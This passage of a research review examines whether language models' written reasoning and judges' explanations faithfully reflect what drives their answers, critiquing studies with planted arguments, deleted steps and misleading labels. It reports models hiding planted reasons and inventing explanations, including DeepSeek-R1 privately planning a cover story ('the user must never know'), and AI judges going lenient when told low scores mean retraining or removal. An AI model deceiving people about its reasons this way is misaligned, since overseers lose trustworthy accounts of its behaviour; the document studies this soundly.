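- Filler. The experimenters replace the whole chain of thought with rows of dots. The dots give the model more text to process, and so more computation, but no reasoning in words. If they raise accuracy, the model can do useful work that its written steps don't reveal.

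The dots didn't improve accuracy, and paraphrasing hardly changed it. The results of the other two tests varied widely by task. The full chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model could already answer 82% to 96% of the science questions without writing out any steps, compared with 28% of the algebra problems, so it needed the steps much less for science.

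Reasoning can also affect answers without improving them much. Answers to a set of logic questions depended on the chain of thought more than answers to any other set except algebra, yet the chain of thought raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%.

Lanham and colleagues found that, on seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. In a separate test on sums, models depended less on written steps as they got larger and as the sums got easier. These models are long obsolete, but the pattern suggests that a capable model given an easy question will often write steps it doesn't need.

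### Removing one sentence at a time

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) ran a finer version of the test on 16 newer models. They removed one sentence of the reasoning, showed the model the question and the remaining sentences, and asked for the answer again. Then they showed it the question with each sentence by itself.

A step is necessary if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if the model gives the same answer when it sees only that step. A model's necessity and sufficiency scores are the percentages of its steps that meet each definition. Suppose a model writes six steps, two of which change the answer when removed individually and one of which is enough on its own to produce the original answer. The model's necessity score is then 33% and its sufficiency score is 17%. Basu and Chakraborty expect high necessity and low sufficiency from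 a model that really builds each step on the others.

They used up to six tasks per model: judging whether film reviews were positive, solving school maths problems, identifying news topics, and answering medical exam, common-sense and school science questions. Most results come from 133 to 500 questions per task. The table gives some of the results for the first two tasks.

| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, maths | Sufficiency, maths |
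|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Most of the general-purpose models scored under 18% on necessity in these two tasks, though MiniMax-M2.5 was a clear exception. Basu and Chakraborty call the reasoning of most of the general-purpose models "decorative". OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, scored 74% to 88% on five of the six tasks and 24% on the medical questions.

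That word overstates the evidence. One review said only that the film was "very, very slow". GPT-5.4 wrote five steps about it, and removing any one of them didn't change its verdict of "negative". But the model could still see the review, which is easy to classify without five steps of analysis. The sufficiency test has the same problem, because the prompt with a single step also contained the review. When Basu and Chakraborty wrote reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, Claude's necessity was 35%, up from 3% on reviews with one obvious signal.

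A chain of reasoning can also matter as a whole even when no single sentence does. Writing out the steps raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on maths by 55 percentage points, yet removing one step changed its answer only 3.6% of the time. Sentences often repeat each other's content. In the Huhulian example, deleting the sentence about 30% loses no information if the next one still contains "24% of 30%".

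Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation for GPT-5.4, but their argument reads an inequality backwards. They reason that if a model has k independent routes to the answer, necessity can be at most 1/k, so a necessity of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes to a simple verdict on a film review. The inequality actually implies at most 1,000 routes. Two would be enough, since breaking one leaves the other intact.

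The o4-mini figures have a different problem. A film review is either positive or negative, so a model that guessed would match its earlier verdict about half the time. Given only one reasoning step, o4-mini matched it 1.6% of the time. Shuffling the sentences changed its verdict in 91% of trials. It is hard to see how careful reasoning would produce these results. One possible cause is that o4-mini often gave an empty or unreadable reply, which the scoring program counted as a changed answer. Basu and Chakraborty don't explain the 1.6% figure, but they had already found a scoring error of this kind in the program that read answers about news topics. Correcting it lowered Claude's necessity on that task from 73% to 3.5%. The contrast between o4-mini and the general-purpose models may be real, but its size is doubtful.

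### Inert but true, influential but false

Even a perfectly run removal test would leave two gaps.

A written step that has no effect on the answer may still accurately describe how the model calculated it. When Lanham and colleagues asked a model for 264 + 964, it split 964 into 900 and 64, got 1164 + 64, and answered 1228. If the model had already added the numbers this way internally before writing anything, deleting the written step would not change the answer, even though the step described the calculation correctly. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning produced after the answer is settled can still be faithful, and that reasoning produced before then may not be.

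A false step can also affect the answer. The altered sentence about 20% of TV owners was false, but it changed the answer. An invented fault that lowers a judge's score, like the 5-to-4 vote, would also pass the removal test.

After an edit, the model continues from text it didn't write, and it may detect the gap and fill it. Basu and Chakraborty argue mathematically that removing a step measures its causal effect, but their argument assumes that the model processes the shortened text as it would normal reasoning.

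### Planting a flawed argument

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, made a much larger change. They put a complete but flawed argument at the start of a model's thinking and let the model continue. OpenAI's o3 wrote the arguments for 7,186 problems in seven areas, including programming, mathematics, legal decisions and reviews of scientific papers. Han and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models and counted only the cases where the planted argument supported a different conclusion from the model's own. To count as faithful, a model had to meet three conditions:

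- In a normal run, its reasoning and answer agreed, or it explained why they didn't.
- The same was true in the run with the planted argument.
- The planted argument changed the conclusion of either the model's own reasoning or its final answer.

By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Most failures came from the second condition. Typically the reasoning supported one answer and the model then gave another without identifying the error, which Han and colleagues call a silent correction. The pass rate was 24% in programming and 28% in mathematics, compared with 70% in legal decisions. Han and colleagues suggest that a mathematical error forces the model to depart from its earlier reasoning at some point, while a legal argument leaves more than one defensible conclusion.

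Under the third condition, a model can fail for doing what a careful person would do. Suppose it reads the planted argument, explains why the second step is wrong, and returns to its original answer. It fails because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Some of the 49.7% may therefore be good behaviour. Han and colleagues found that failures of the third condition were less common than inconsistencies, so excluding those failures would probably lower the figure but not eliminate the problem.

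This also complicates a disagreement about training. Basu and Chakraborty say that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, makes reasoning steps matter. Han and colleagues found that adding it after training on example answers lowered their faithfulness score, from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. The two tests give credit for different things. A model that has learned to reach the right answer may be better at repairing a planted error, and the repair can lower its *RFEval* score whether or not the model explains it.

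Basu and Chakraborty's evidence on this point is weak. They classed Grok 4's reasoning mode as trained without reinforcement learning because of how it behaved in their tests. But when xAI launched the model in 2025, it said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. The mode's low necessity scores therefore count against their explanation.

### Asking the model why its answer changed

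Experimenters who plant a reason can also compare it with the reason the model later gives. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models 50 questions such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." Each question had an item that the models almost always included, in this case Einstein.

They then planted a reason to omit the item in the model's thinking. The extreme version contained an outburst about hating humans, and the milder one contained a claim that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. They then asked the model, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" A reply counted as disclosure only if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own.

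| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Item still listed, milder reason | Disclosed, extreme reason | Disclosed, milder reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without a planted reason, all three models listed the item more than 99% of the time. The planted text clearly affected their answers, but they seldom cited it, especially when it was hateful.

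Hao and colleagues sorted the other replies into invented explanations and evasive ones, but published a rate only for disclosure. After an extreme reason, the two kinds together made up 82.1% to 99.0% of replies. An evasive reply might say that there are many great scientists to choose from. One invented explanation, from R1, was that Einstein's main work had its impact too early in the century for the list, although the question was about the whole century.

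The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues first say they asked the follow-up question only when a model had left the item out, but later say they asked it after all 30,000 responses with a planted reason. If the later description is right, some models had to explain an omission they hadn't made. R1 left the item out of 56.4% of its lists after the milder reason, so its disclosure rate of 35.3% across all lists could be as high as 63% across the lists that left the item out. For the extreme reason, the same correction only raises R1's rate from 5% to about 7%.

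In one case study, the instructions told R1 that its thinking was private. In one transcript, R1 used its thinking during the follow-up to plan a cover story and wrote "the user must never know." This looks like deliberate deception. R1 could instead have treated the planted text as confidential, but that wouldn't justify a false explanation.

An AI judge may rely on its written notes to reach a score and still give a different reason when someone asks about the score afterward. If anyone has kept the notes, they are better evidence than the later explanation.

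### Predicting other answers from an explanation

All of these experiments test for failures. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether explanations are useful. An explanation that accurately describes how a model decides should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether he has heart disease, and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will decide about another patient who differs in one or two details, such as age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the predictor's missing accuracy that the explanation recovers:

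gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Here A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is its accuracy with it. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of the 30 points it could have risen.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, with five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives a gain of 11% to 37%. The cases came from real data, so the result doesn't depend on strange planted text or on tricking the model. This is the best evidence so far that models' explanations contain information about their behaviour.

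It is less clear how much of that information is specific to the particular model. Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations from a model in a different family that had reached the same answer. These explanations gave gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, so they did seem to contain some information about the model that another model's explanations lacked. But most of the benefit came from having any sensible explanation of the answer.

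Some explanations were also badly misleading. All five predictors guessed wrong after reading 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, a car could carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. Explanations helped least on such dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, and most on predicting diabetes, with 43%.

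The predictors in that experiment were language models, and people may gain less from the same kind of text. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% without its explanations to 63.4% with them, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Two language models doing a similar task improved their accuracy by about 15 and 30 percentage points on average. The group of volunteers was small, and GPT-4 is an old model.

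## Judges swayed by labels they never mention

Researchers can test an AI judge much as they test models by adding hints to questions. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, using false labels about who wrote a text or when it was written.

The experiment used 100 pairs of texts from each of two collections: ELI5, which contains answers to factual questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and LitBench, which contains short creative writing. Six models picked the better text in each pair and gave a brief reason. After the two texts, the prompt included a one-sentence label for each. For example, one label was "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)", while the other text was dated to 1950. A second run swapped the labels and kept everything else the same. Other labels gave the source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown)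 or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education.

Marioriyad and colleagues define two rates. The verdict shift rate is the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that explicitly refer to the label, for example by praising "the newer response". Some of their results:

| Judge | Texts | Labels | Shift | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
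| Claude 3 Haiku | Creative | 2025 or 1950 | 71% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Factual | 2025 or 1950 | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual | 2025 or 1950 | 32% | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Creative | Educated or uneducated | 74% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Creative | Human or language model | 45% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual | Black or white | −3% | 46% |

Claude 3 Haiku strongly preferred stories labelled as new, but none of its rationales mentioned the date. On factual answers, the date shifted the judgments of GPT-4o and Qwen3 by about the same amount, although GPT-4o never mentioned it and Qwen3 mentioned it in more than half of its rationales. Mentioning a cue therefore doesn't remove its effect. In the last row, by contrast, Qwen3 often mentioned ethnicity but didn't show much preference either way.

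GPT-4o also favored sources with more authority. When the alternative was a factual answer from an unknown source, it preferred a human's answer by 7 points and an expert's by 18. Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani had found the same order of preference with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *The Silent Judge* (2025).

### What the two rates leave out

The "Shift" column isn't the share of changed verdicts that Marioriyad and colleagues define. Their tables give the difference between how often the judge picks the first text under one arrangement of the labels and how often it picks it under the other. Suppose that, out of n pairs, the judge's choice follows a label in a pairs and goes against it in b pairs. Then

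share of changed verdicts = (a + b) / n

tabulated shift = (a − b) / n

If 40 of 100 choices follow the "new" label and 8 follow the "old" one, 48% of the verdicts have changed, but the table shows 32%. The two figures match only when every change goes in the same direction. The tables must contain differences, because some entries are negative and a share can't be.

Changes in opposite directions cancel out in these differences, so more verdicts may have changed than the differences show. This strengthens the finding for Claude 3 Haiku, because at least 71 of its 100 verdicts must have changed. It weakens the finding about gender. The differences there ran from about −6 to 4 points, and Marioriyad and colleagues concluded that the judges were effectively insensitive to the label. However, a judge that switched to the man's text in 20 pairs and to the woman's in 20 others would get a zero.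 The figures rule out a large, consistent preference, but the labels could still have changed many verdicts.

The acknowledgment rate covers all the rationales, not just those for verdicts that the label changed. A rate of zero still means that the judge never mentioned the label in those cases, but Qwen3's 57% doesn't show how often it mentioned the date when the date changed its verdict. The count of mentions can also be wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a keyword search and human labelling gave different results for 5 of 50 responses, and in all five the search found an acknowledgment where the labeller saw none.

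The judge also gave its reason after making its choice, and it only had to explain why the text was better, not what had influenced the choice. This makes it less surprising that the judge didn't mention the label, but anyone who relied on its explanations to look for bias would still miss it.

Some of these labels may be partly relevant. A reader might reasonably distrust a scientific explanation because it dates from 1950, though a story's date seems a weaker reason to mark it down. Labels also sway people. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people judging literary style chose the AI's text 47.8% of the time when it was labeled correctly and 61.5% of the time when it was falsely labeled as human writing. That 13.7-point difference is close to the 16 points found for GPT-4o with the same kind of label on LitBench, though the texts and tasks were different.

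### Judges told what their verdicts will cause

A judge may also be told what will happen to the model it is judging. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) collected 1,520 responses that ranged from harmless to openly dangerous. Three judges marked each one safe or unsafe under four versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task, for a total of 18,240 judgments.

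One version was neutral. Another added that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, and a third said they would be permanently removed from use. The fourth said that models with high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

The judges generally became more lenient. In the main example, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 judged subtly harmful responses to requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. It marked 33.1% of the responses unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% when told about deployment, a drop of 9.8 points. Gupta and colleagues call this the peak effect, although their full results include a 12.5-point drop for DeepSeek-V3 on more ordinary questions.

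The typical effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points across two safety benchmarks, but averaging the individual results in their appendix gives only 0.3 to 2.6. Judges became more lenient in 46 of those 72 results, stricter in 16, and didn't change in 10. Some of the leniency was an improvement, because the judges marked fewer harmless responses unsafe.

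The consequences may not have caused the change. Gupta and colleagues expected the promise of deployment to make judges stricter, since approving a dangerous model would then do more harm, but it mostly made them more lenient. They suggest that training has taught models to avoid conflict. A simpler possibility is that any extra paragraph headed "important context" would shift some verdicts, but they didn't test one that left out the consequences.

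They also report that the judges never acknowledged these warnings, but they checked only the R1 model. They searched its reasoning for keywords such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently", and found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgments. At least a few of these words should have appeared by chance in thousands of passages about dangerous chemicals and other harms, so a count of zero suggests that the search may not have worked. The judges may well have said nothing about the warnings, but this search is weak evidence for that.

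### Five ways to label the same summaries

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open-weight models to compare two summaries of the same document. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 of these pairs; one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. A judge therefore had little reason to prefer either summary, so a strong preference that appeared with the labels would suggest that the labels had influenced it.

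The labels attributed a summary either to a language model or to a traditional program that copies sentences from the document. There were five conditions:

- Blind: the judge sees no labels.
- Truth: summary 1 has the language-model label and summary 2 the traditional one. (When a language model wrote both, the second label is actually false.)
- Flip: the two labels are swapped.
- Placebo: the summaries carry credible-looking badges that give no useful information.
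- Reveal-After: the judge gives a verdict under the flipped labels, then sees the Truth labels and can change its mind.

The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred summary 1 when it gave its verdict directly. The judges could have answered "tie", but never did in these tests.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
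| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Adding labels changed the verdicts. The judges strongly preferred summary 1 in the Truth condition, where it had the language-model label, and still preferred it in the Flip condition, where summary 2 had that label. They seem to have reacted to the presence of labels regardless of their content. A habit of choosing the first summary could explain this, but Tapwal and colleagues say they randomised the order.

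In the Reveal-After condition, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, but the table doesn't support reading this as a strong response to the corrected labels. Mistral always preferred summary 1 under both Flip and Truth, yet when Truth labels replaced the flipped ones, it changed 76% of its verdicts, moving away from the choice it made when it saw the Truth labels from the start. Perhaps being asked again was enough to make it change its answer. To find out, Tapwal and colleagues would have had to ask again without changing the labels.

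### Recording the evidence before scoring

Tapwal and colleagues' remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, has the judge gather evidence before it gives a verdict. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them. The notes are then locked, and the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each quality, using only the notes. The summary with the highest total wins.

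When the judges locked their evidence, they changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts after the labels were revealed, down from 76% to 85%. Much of this drop came from ties. These judges called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties without labels, and that share hardly changed when labels appeared. A judge that always answered "tie" would do even better on this test, because it would never change a verdict.

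A more informative comparison is with a third method, in which the judges considered the same four qualities but didn't lock their notes. These judges called 71% to 84% of the pairs ties without labels, but only 8% to 22% with the Truth labels. Locking therefore seems to have done more than encourage ties, because both methods produced many ties without labels, but only the judges who locked their notes kept them when the labels were added.

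It is less clear whether those judges can still recognise a better summary. If the method prevents bias only because judges call nearly everything a tie, it would be little use for ranking systems that differ in quality. Tapwal and colleagues also had judges compare language-model summaries with ones made by traditional programs, and the judges preferred the language model's almost every time, but the paper doesn't say whether the judges in that test had locked their evidence.

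### Should an explanation leave the verdict unchanged?

Tapwal and colleagues' formal definition of a faithful explanation is

Pr(r | X, e) = Pr(r | X)

where r is the judge's ranking, X is the evidence in the texts, and e is the explanation. In words, once the texts are known, seeing the explanation shouldn't change the probability of any verdict. The aim is to exclude explanations that bring in hidden influences, but the definition also excludes good explanations.

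A judge scoring the swimming-pool summary with the wrong month might notice the mistake and write it down in 70% of its runs, giving a 4 in those runs and a 5 in the rest. The probability of a 4 would then be 0.7 overall but 1 when the explanation mentions the wrong month. The equation fails even though the explanation correctly reports why the judge took off a point. If the judge instead wrote its reasons at random, with no connection to its score, the equation would hold. Those reasons would be unfaithful on the view that a faithful reason must influence the score.

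The definition also gives the wrong result when a judge omits a cause of its score. Suppose a judge gives the summary a 3 when a label says a schoolchild wrote it and a 4 otherwise, and half the prompts have this label. If the judge always mentions the label when it is present, its explanation reveals which score it gave, so the equation fails and the judge counts as unfaithful. If it only ever mentions the month, its explanation reveals nothing about the score, so the equation holds and the judge counts as faithful, even though it never mentions the label that lowered its score.

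Tapwal and colleagues say this definition is hard to test directly, so they use two other conditions, which they call cue invariance. When a label changes, the verdicts and measurable features of the explanations should stay the same. An unbiased judge should meet both conditions. But if a label does change the verdict, a faithful explanation has to change too, because it has to mention the label. Cue invariance therefore tests whether a judge ignores labels, not whether its explanations are faithful.

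Their measurements of how much the explanations changed are also doubtful. They report changes of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the verdict stayed the same. By their formula, the numerical representations of the two explanations would have to point in largely opposite directions, which is implausible for explanations of the same verdict on the same texts.

### Tests on newer judges

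Newer models have replaced most of these judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They sent each original prompt twice to measure the share of verdicts that changed by chance, then subtracted it from the share that changed when they added a cue. Unlike Marioriyad and colleagues' tables, this measure counts changes in both directions. The table gives the extra changes per 100 verdicts.

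| Cue | GPT-4o | 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Note on an assistant's identity, such as "Black" | 3 | 0 to 2 |
| Note calling an assistant a software engineer | 4 | −1 to 2 |
| Strong model's name on the worse answer, weaker model's on the better | 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Answer rewritten in an emotional tone | 30 | 29 to 38 |

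In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, the newer judges hardly reacted to labels. But GPT-4o didn't react much either, although labels had swayed it in Marioriyad and colleagues' tests. Lukassen and colleagues' prompt told judges to be objective and not to favour certain names, which may have reduced the labels' effect. The small effects therefore don't show that newer models are better at ignoring labels.

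The large effects aren't all mistakes. The newer judges tended to reject answers with invented citations, such as one that credited Nelson Mandela with a statement about the last step in a bird leaving its nest. Rewriting an answer in an angry tone may also make it worse. Lukassen and colleagues didn't measure whether the judges mentioned any of these cues.

Other labels still affect recent models. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to score sets of story ideas on a 7-point scale. All the ideas came from the same prewritten list, so a model couldn't recognise its own writing style. Sets labelled as the judge's own selection scored about 4.9 on average, and sets labelled as another language model's selection scored 4.5. The label had this effect whether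 it was true or false, and all ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own.

A false expert opinion can have a much larger effect, even on a judge that checks the facts itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges tools to inspect the results of tasks that AI agents had attempted. They then added a note that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict from the judge's. The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task.

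In one example, the agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there, then deferred to the expert and failed the agent. Brown and colleagues used a panel of three models to classify such reversals. In 67% to 75% of the reversals by Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. The two open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped investigating early. When a judge openly defers to an expert, a reader can see why it made the mistake. But this classification doesn't record how often the judges mentioned the note, so it can't be compared with an acknowledgment rate.

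Brown and colleagues also tried some remedies on Sonnet 4.6. Without them, the note overturned 18% of its correct verdicts. Requiring the judge to cite specific evidence for each of the task's requirements lowered this only to 16%. Tapwal and colleagues found a much larger gain with locked evidence, but their method also made the judge finish its notes before considering a verdict. A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable lowered the figure to 5%. However, the warning also reduced how often a note giving the right verdict corrected a wrong one, from 30% to 12%.

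## TIGERScore: penalties for errors that are not there

TIGERScore's score is the sum of the penalties for the errors it lists, including any it invented. The score therefore always depends on that list, whereas the judges in the label experiments could reach a verdict without using the reasons they wrote.

TIGERScore reads an instruction, such as "Translate the following text from Chinese to English", along with the source and the text it judges. It then lists the errors it finds. For each one, it quotes the incorrect words and gives the type of error (fluency, for example), an explanation with a suggested correction, and a penalty between −5 and −0.5. A text with no listed errors scores 0, the best possible score, and there is no lower limit.

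Jiang and colleagues built TIGERScore by training two versions of Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on about 42,000 examples with error lists written by GPT-4. Two features of this data may encourage invented errors. GPT-4 could usually see a reference text (a good answer to the same task), but TIGERScore has to find errors without one. Most of the training texts also had one or two listed errors and fewer had none, so the model may have learned to expect an error. Jiang and colleagues argue instead that this mix helps the model avoid inventing errors in correct texts.

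An earlier system, InstructScore, worked in much the same way. In *INSTRUCTSCORE*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to compare a text with a reference and list up to five errors per sentence. The model takes off 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. Xu and colleagues found that some of the listed errors weren't errors, and that others quoted words the text didn't contain. In one translation, the model reported a major error in the phrase "whole family loves reading", which appeared only in the reference.

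### What one invented penalty does

For example, Summary A of the swimming-pool article might give the wrong month, a 1-point error, while Summary B gets both the month and the reason for the closure wrong, for a total penalty of 2 points. A should score −1 and B −2, so A should rank higher.

Now suppose the judge finds all of these faults but also takes 3 points off A for giving the vote as 5 to 4, which A doesn't do. A drops to −4 and B wins. The score follows exactly from the listed reasons, but one of them is false.

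A judge can also miss real faults. Let F be the points it takes off for real faults, I the points it takes off for invented ones, and M the points it should have taken off for faults it missed. It takes off F + I when it should take off F + M, so the number of points it takes off in error is

(F + I) − (F + M) = I − M

This assumes that the judge gives each real fault the right penalty. If it doesn't, the difference adds to the error. For summary A, I is 3 and M is 0, so the score is 3 points too low.

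The two kinds of mistake can also cancel out. If the judge had missed the wrong month in A and deducted 1 point for an error that was not there, it would still have given A the correct score of −1, but for a false reason.

A would still score higher if the judge had invented the same 3-point error in both summaries. The order changes only when the invented penalties for the better text exceed those for the worse one by more than the real gap between the two, which here is 1 point. Researchers have tried deleting unsupported errors from the lists that translation judges produce.

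### Reference texts that lose points

To look for invented errors, Jiang and colleagues had TIGERScore judge the reference texts themselves. These should be free of errors and so lose no points. The table shows how often the 13-billion-parameter model deducted no points. The last column includes the texts that lost nothing.

| Task | Lost no points | Lost less than 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers to questions | 94.5% | 94.5% |
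| Following instructions | 86.4% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 48.0% | 97.0% |
| Stories | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| Descriptions of data | 23.0% | 94.9% |
| Translation | 21.0% | 83.6% |
| Average | 49.2% | 77.2% |

The smaller model gave a perfect score to 42% of the references on average and to fewer than 4% of the translations. In mathematics the figure was 34%, which was better than the larger model's.

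One objection is that some references do contain errors, because translators make mistakes. Even trained annotators disagree about which translations are error-free. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured human annotators' agreement on this on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.47 for one collection of translations and only 0.10 for another, where the annotators used a more detailed scheme. So when a reference translation loses half a point, the penalty may be correct.

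The objection is fairly convincing for translations, summaries and descriptions of data, since most of the references that lost points lost less than 2. It doesn't work for mathematics, where the references are worked solutions to school problems. It's hard to believe that three quarters of them contain a mistake, and every one that lost points lost at least 2, so minor quibbles don't explain the result. Stories are harder to assess, because readers can reasonably dislike a story that has no errors.

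A judge that never listed any errors would get a perfect score on this test, so a high score could mean that the judge is accurate or that it overlooks faults. The test also doesn't detect errors that a judge invents in texts that have real ones.

### What people found in the lists

Jiang and colleagues also asked human experts to check 50 of TIGERScore's analyses for each of the seven tasks. The analyses listed 459 errors, and the experts found that 164 of them (36%) had faulty explanations. The rate was highest for following instructions, at 9 of 14, although that is a small sample. Most references also kept a perfect score in this task, so TIGERScore seems to have reported errors there rarely but unreliably.

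The experts looked for both made-up content and illogical reasoning, so the 36% isn't the share of penalties that were invented. An explanation can be illogical even when the error is real, and in that case the penalty might still be right.

The paper's summary gives a more favourable figure for the explanations, "70.8% accurate", but it comes from a different question. The experts rated each analysis as a whole from 1 to 5, and Jiang and colleagues counted 3 or higher as positive. Of the 350 analyses, 248 scored at least 3, but only 178, or 51%, scored 4 or 5. An analysis with an invented error could still score 3 if the rest of it was useful.

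GPT-4 rated TIGERScore's analyses even more favorably than the experts did. Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4 20 analyses per task, and it found no invented content or factual errors in 89% of them. The experts had accepted 64% of individual explanations, and their pass rate for whole analyses would normally be lower, because one mistake is enough to fail an analysis. GPT-4 had also written the training data, so it may have shared some of TIGERScore's mistakes. The check also left out flawless texts, where any listed error is an invention. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that GPT-4 is no substitute for human experts.

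Kartáč and colleagues tested TIGERScore on texts about basketball games, a subject it hadn't trained on. It listed 65 errors, and annotators rated 25 of the explanations (38%) as correct. For 42 of the errors, it didn't point to any wording in the text. It marked only 21 passages that contained a real error, while the two versions of their own system marked 303 and 221 on the same texts. TIGERScore's missed errors were probably a bigger problem than its invented ones on these texts, so its scores may well have been too high.

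### Longer texts lose more points

A judge that invents errors at a steady rate per word penalizes longer texts more, which can change rankings. For example, a judge might invent 0.4 errors per 100 words and deduct 2 points for each. A 100-word text then loses 0.8 points on average, and a 300-word text loses 2.4. If the long text is flawless and the short one has a real fault worth 1 point, the long text scores −2.4 on average and the short one −1.8, so the judge ranks the worse text higher.

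Dividing by length fixes this example, because the scores per 100 words become −0.8 and −1.8, but it also shrinks the penalties for real errors in longer texts. A serious error that takes 5 points off the score of a 100-word text would take only 1.7 off that of a 300-word one, even if it misleads readers just as badly.

Jiang and colleagues list the problem among TIGERScore's limitations. They note that a long text often gets several penalties, while a short text that is entirely wrong may get only one. They don't measure how much this affects the scores.

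In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how the length of a passage affects its translation score. They took professional translations in ten language pairs, which they treated as free of errors, and extended each passage from one segment to five, where a segment is a sentence or two. All six automatic scorers they tested gave the longer passages lower average scores in every language pair. One of the six, Gemini 2.5 Pro, listed errors much as TIGERScore does. It deducted between 1.8 and 8.6 more points out of 100 from the longer passages, on a scale that deducts 4 points for a minor error and 20 for a major one.

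Zhang and colleagues consider the drops too large for real translation errors to explain. That is plausible for the largest drop, which equals about two extra minor errors in four added segments. But a drop of 1.8 equals less than half a minor error over the same number of segments, and even careful translators might make errors that often.

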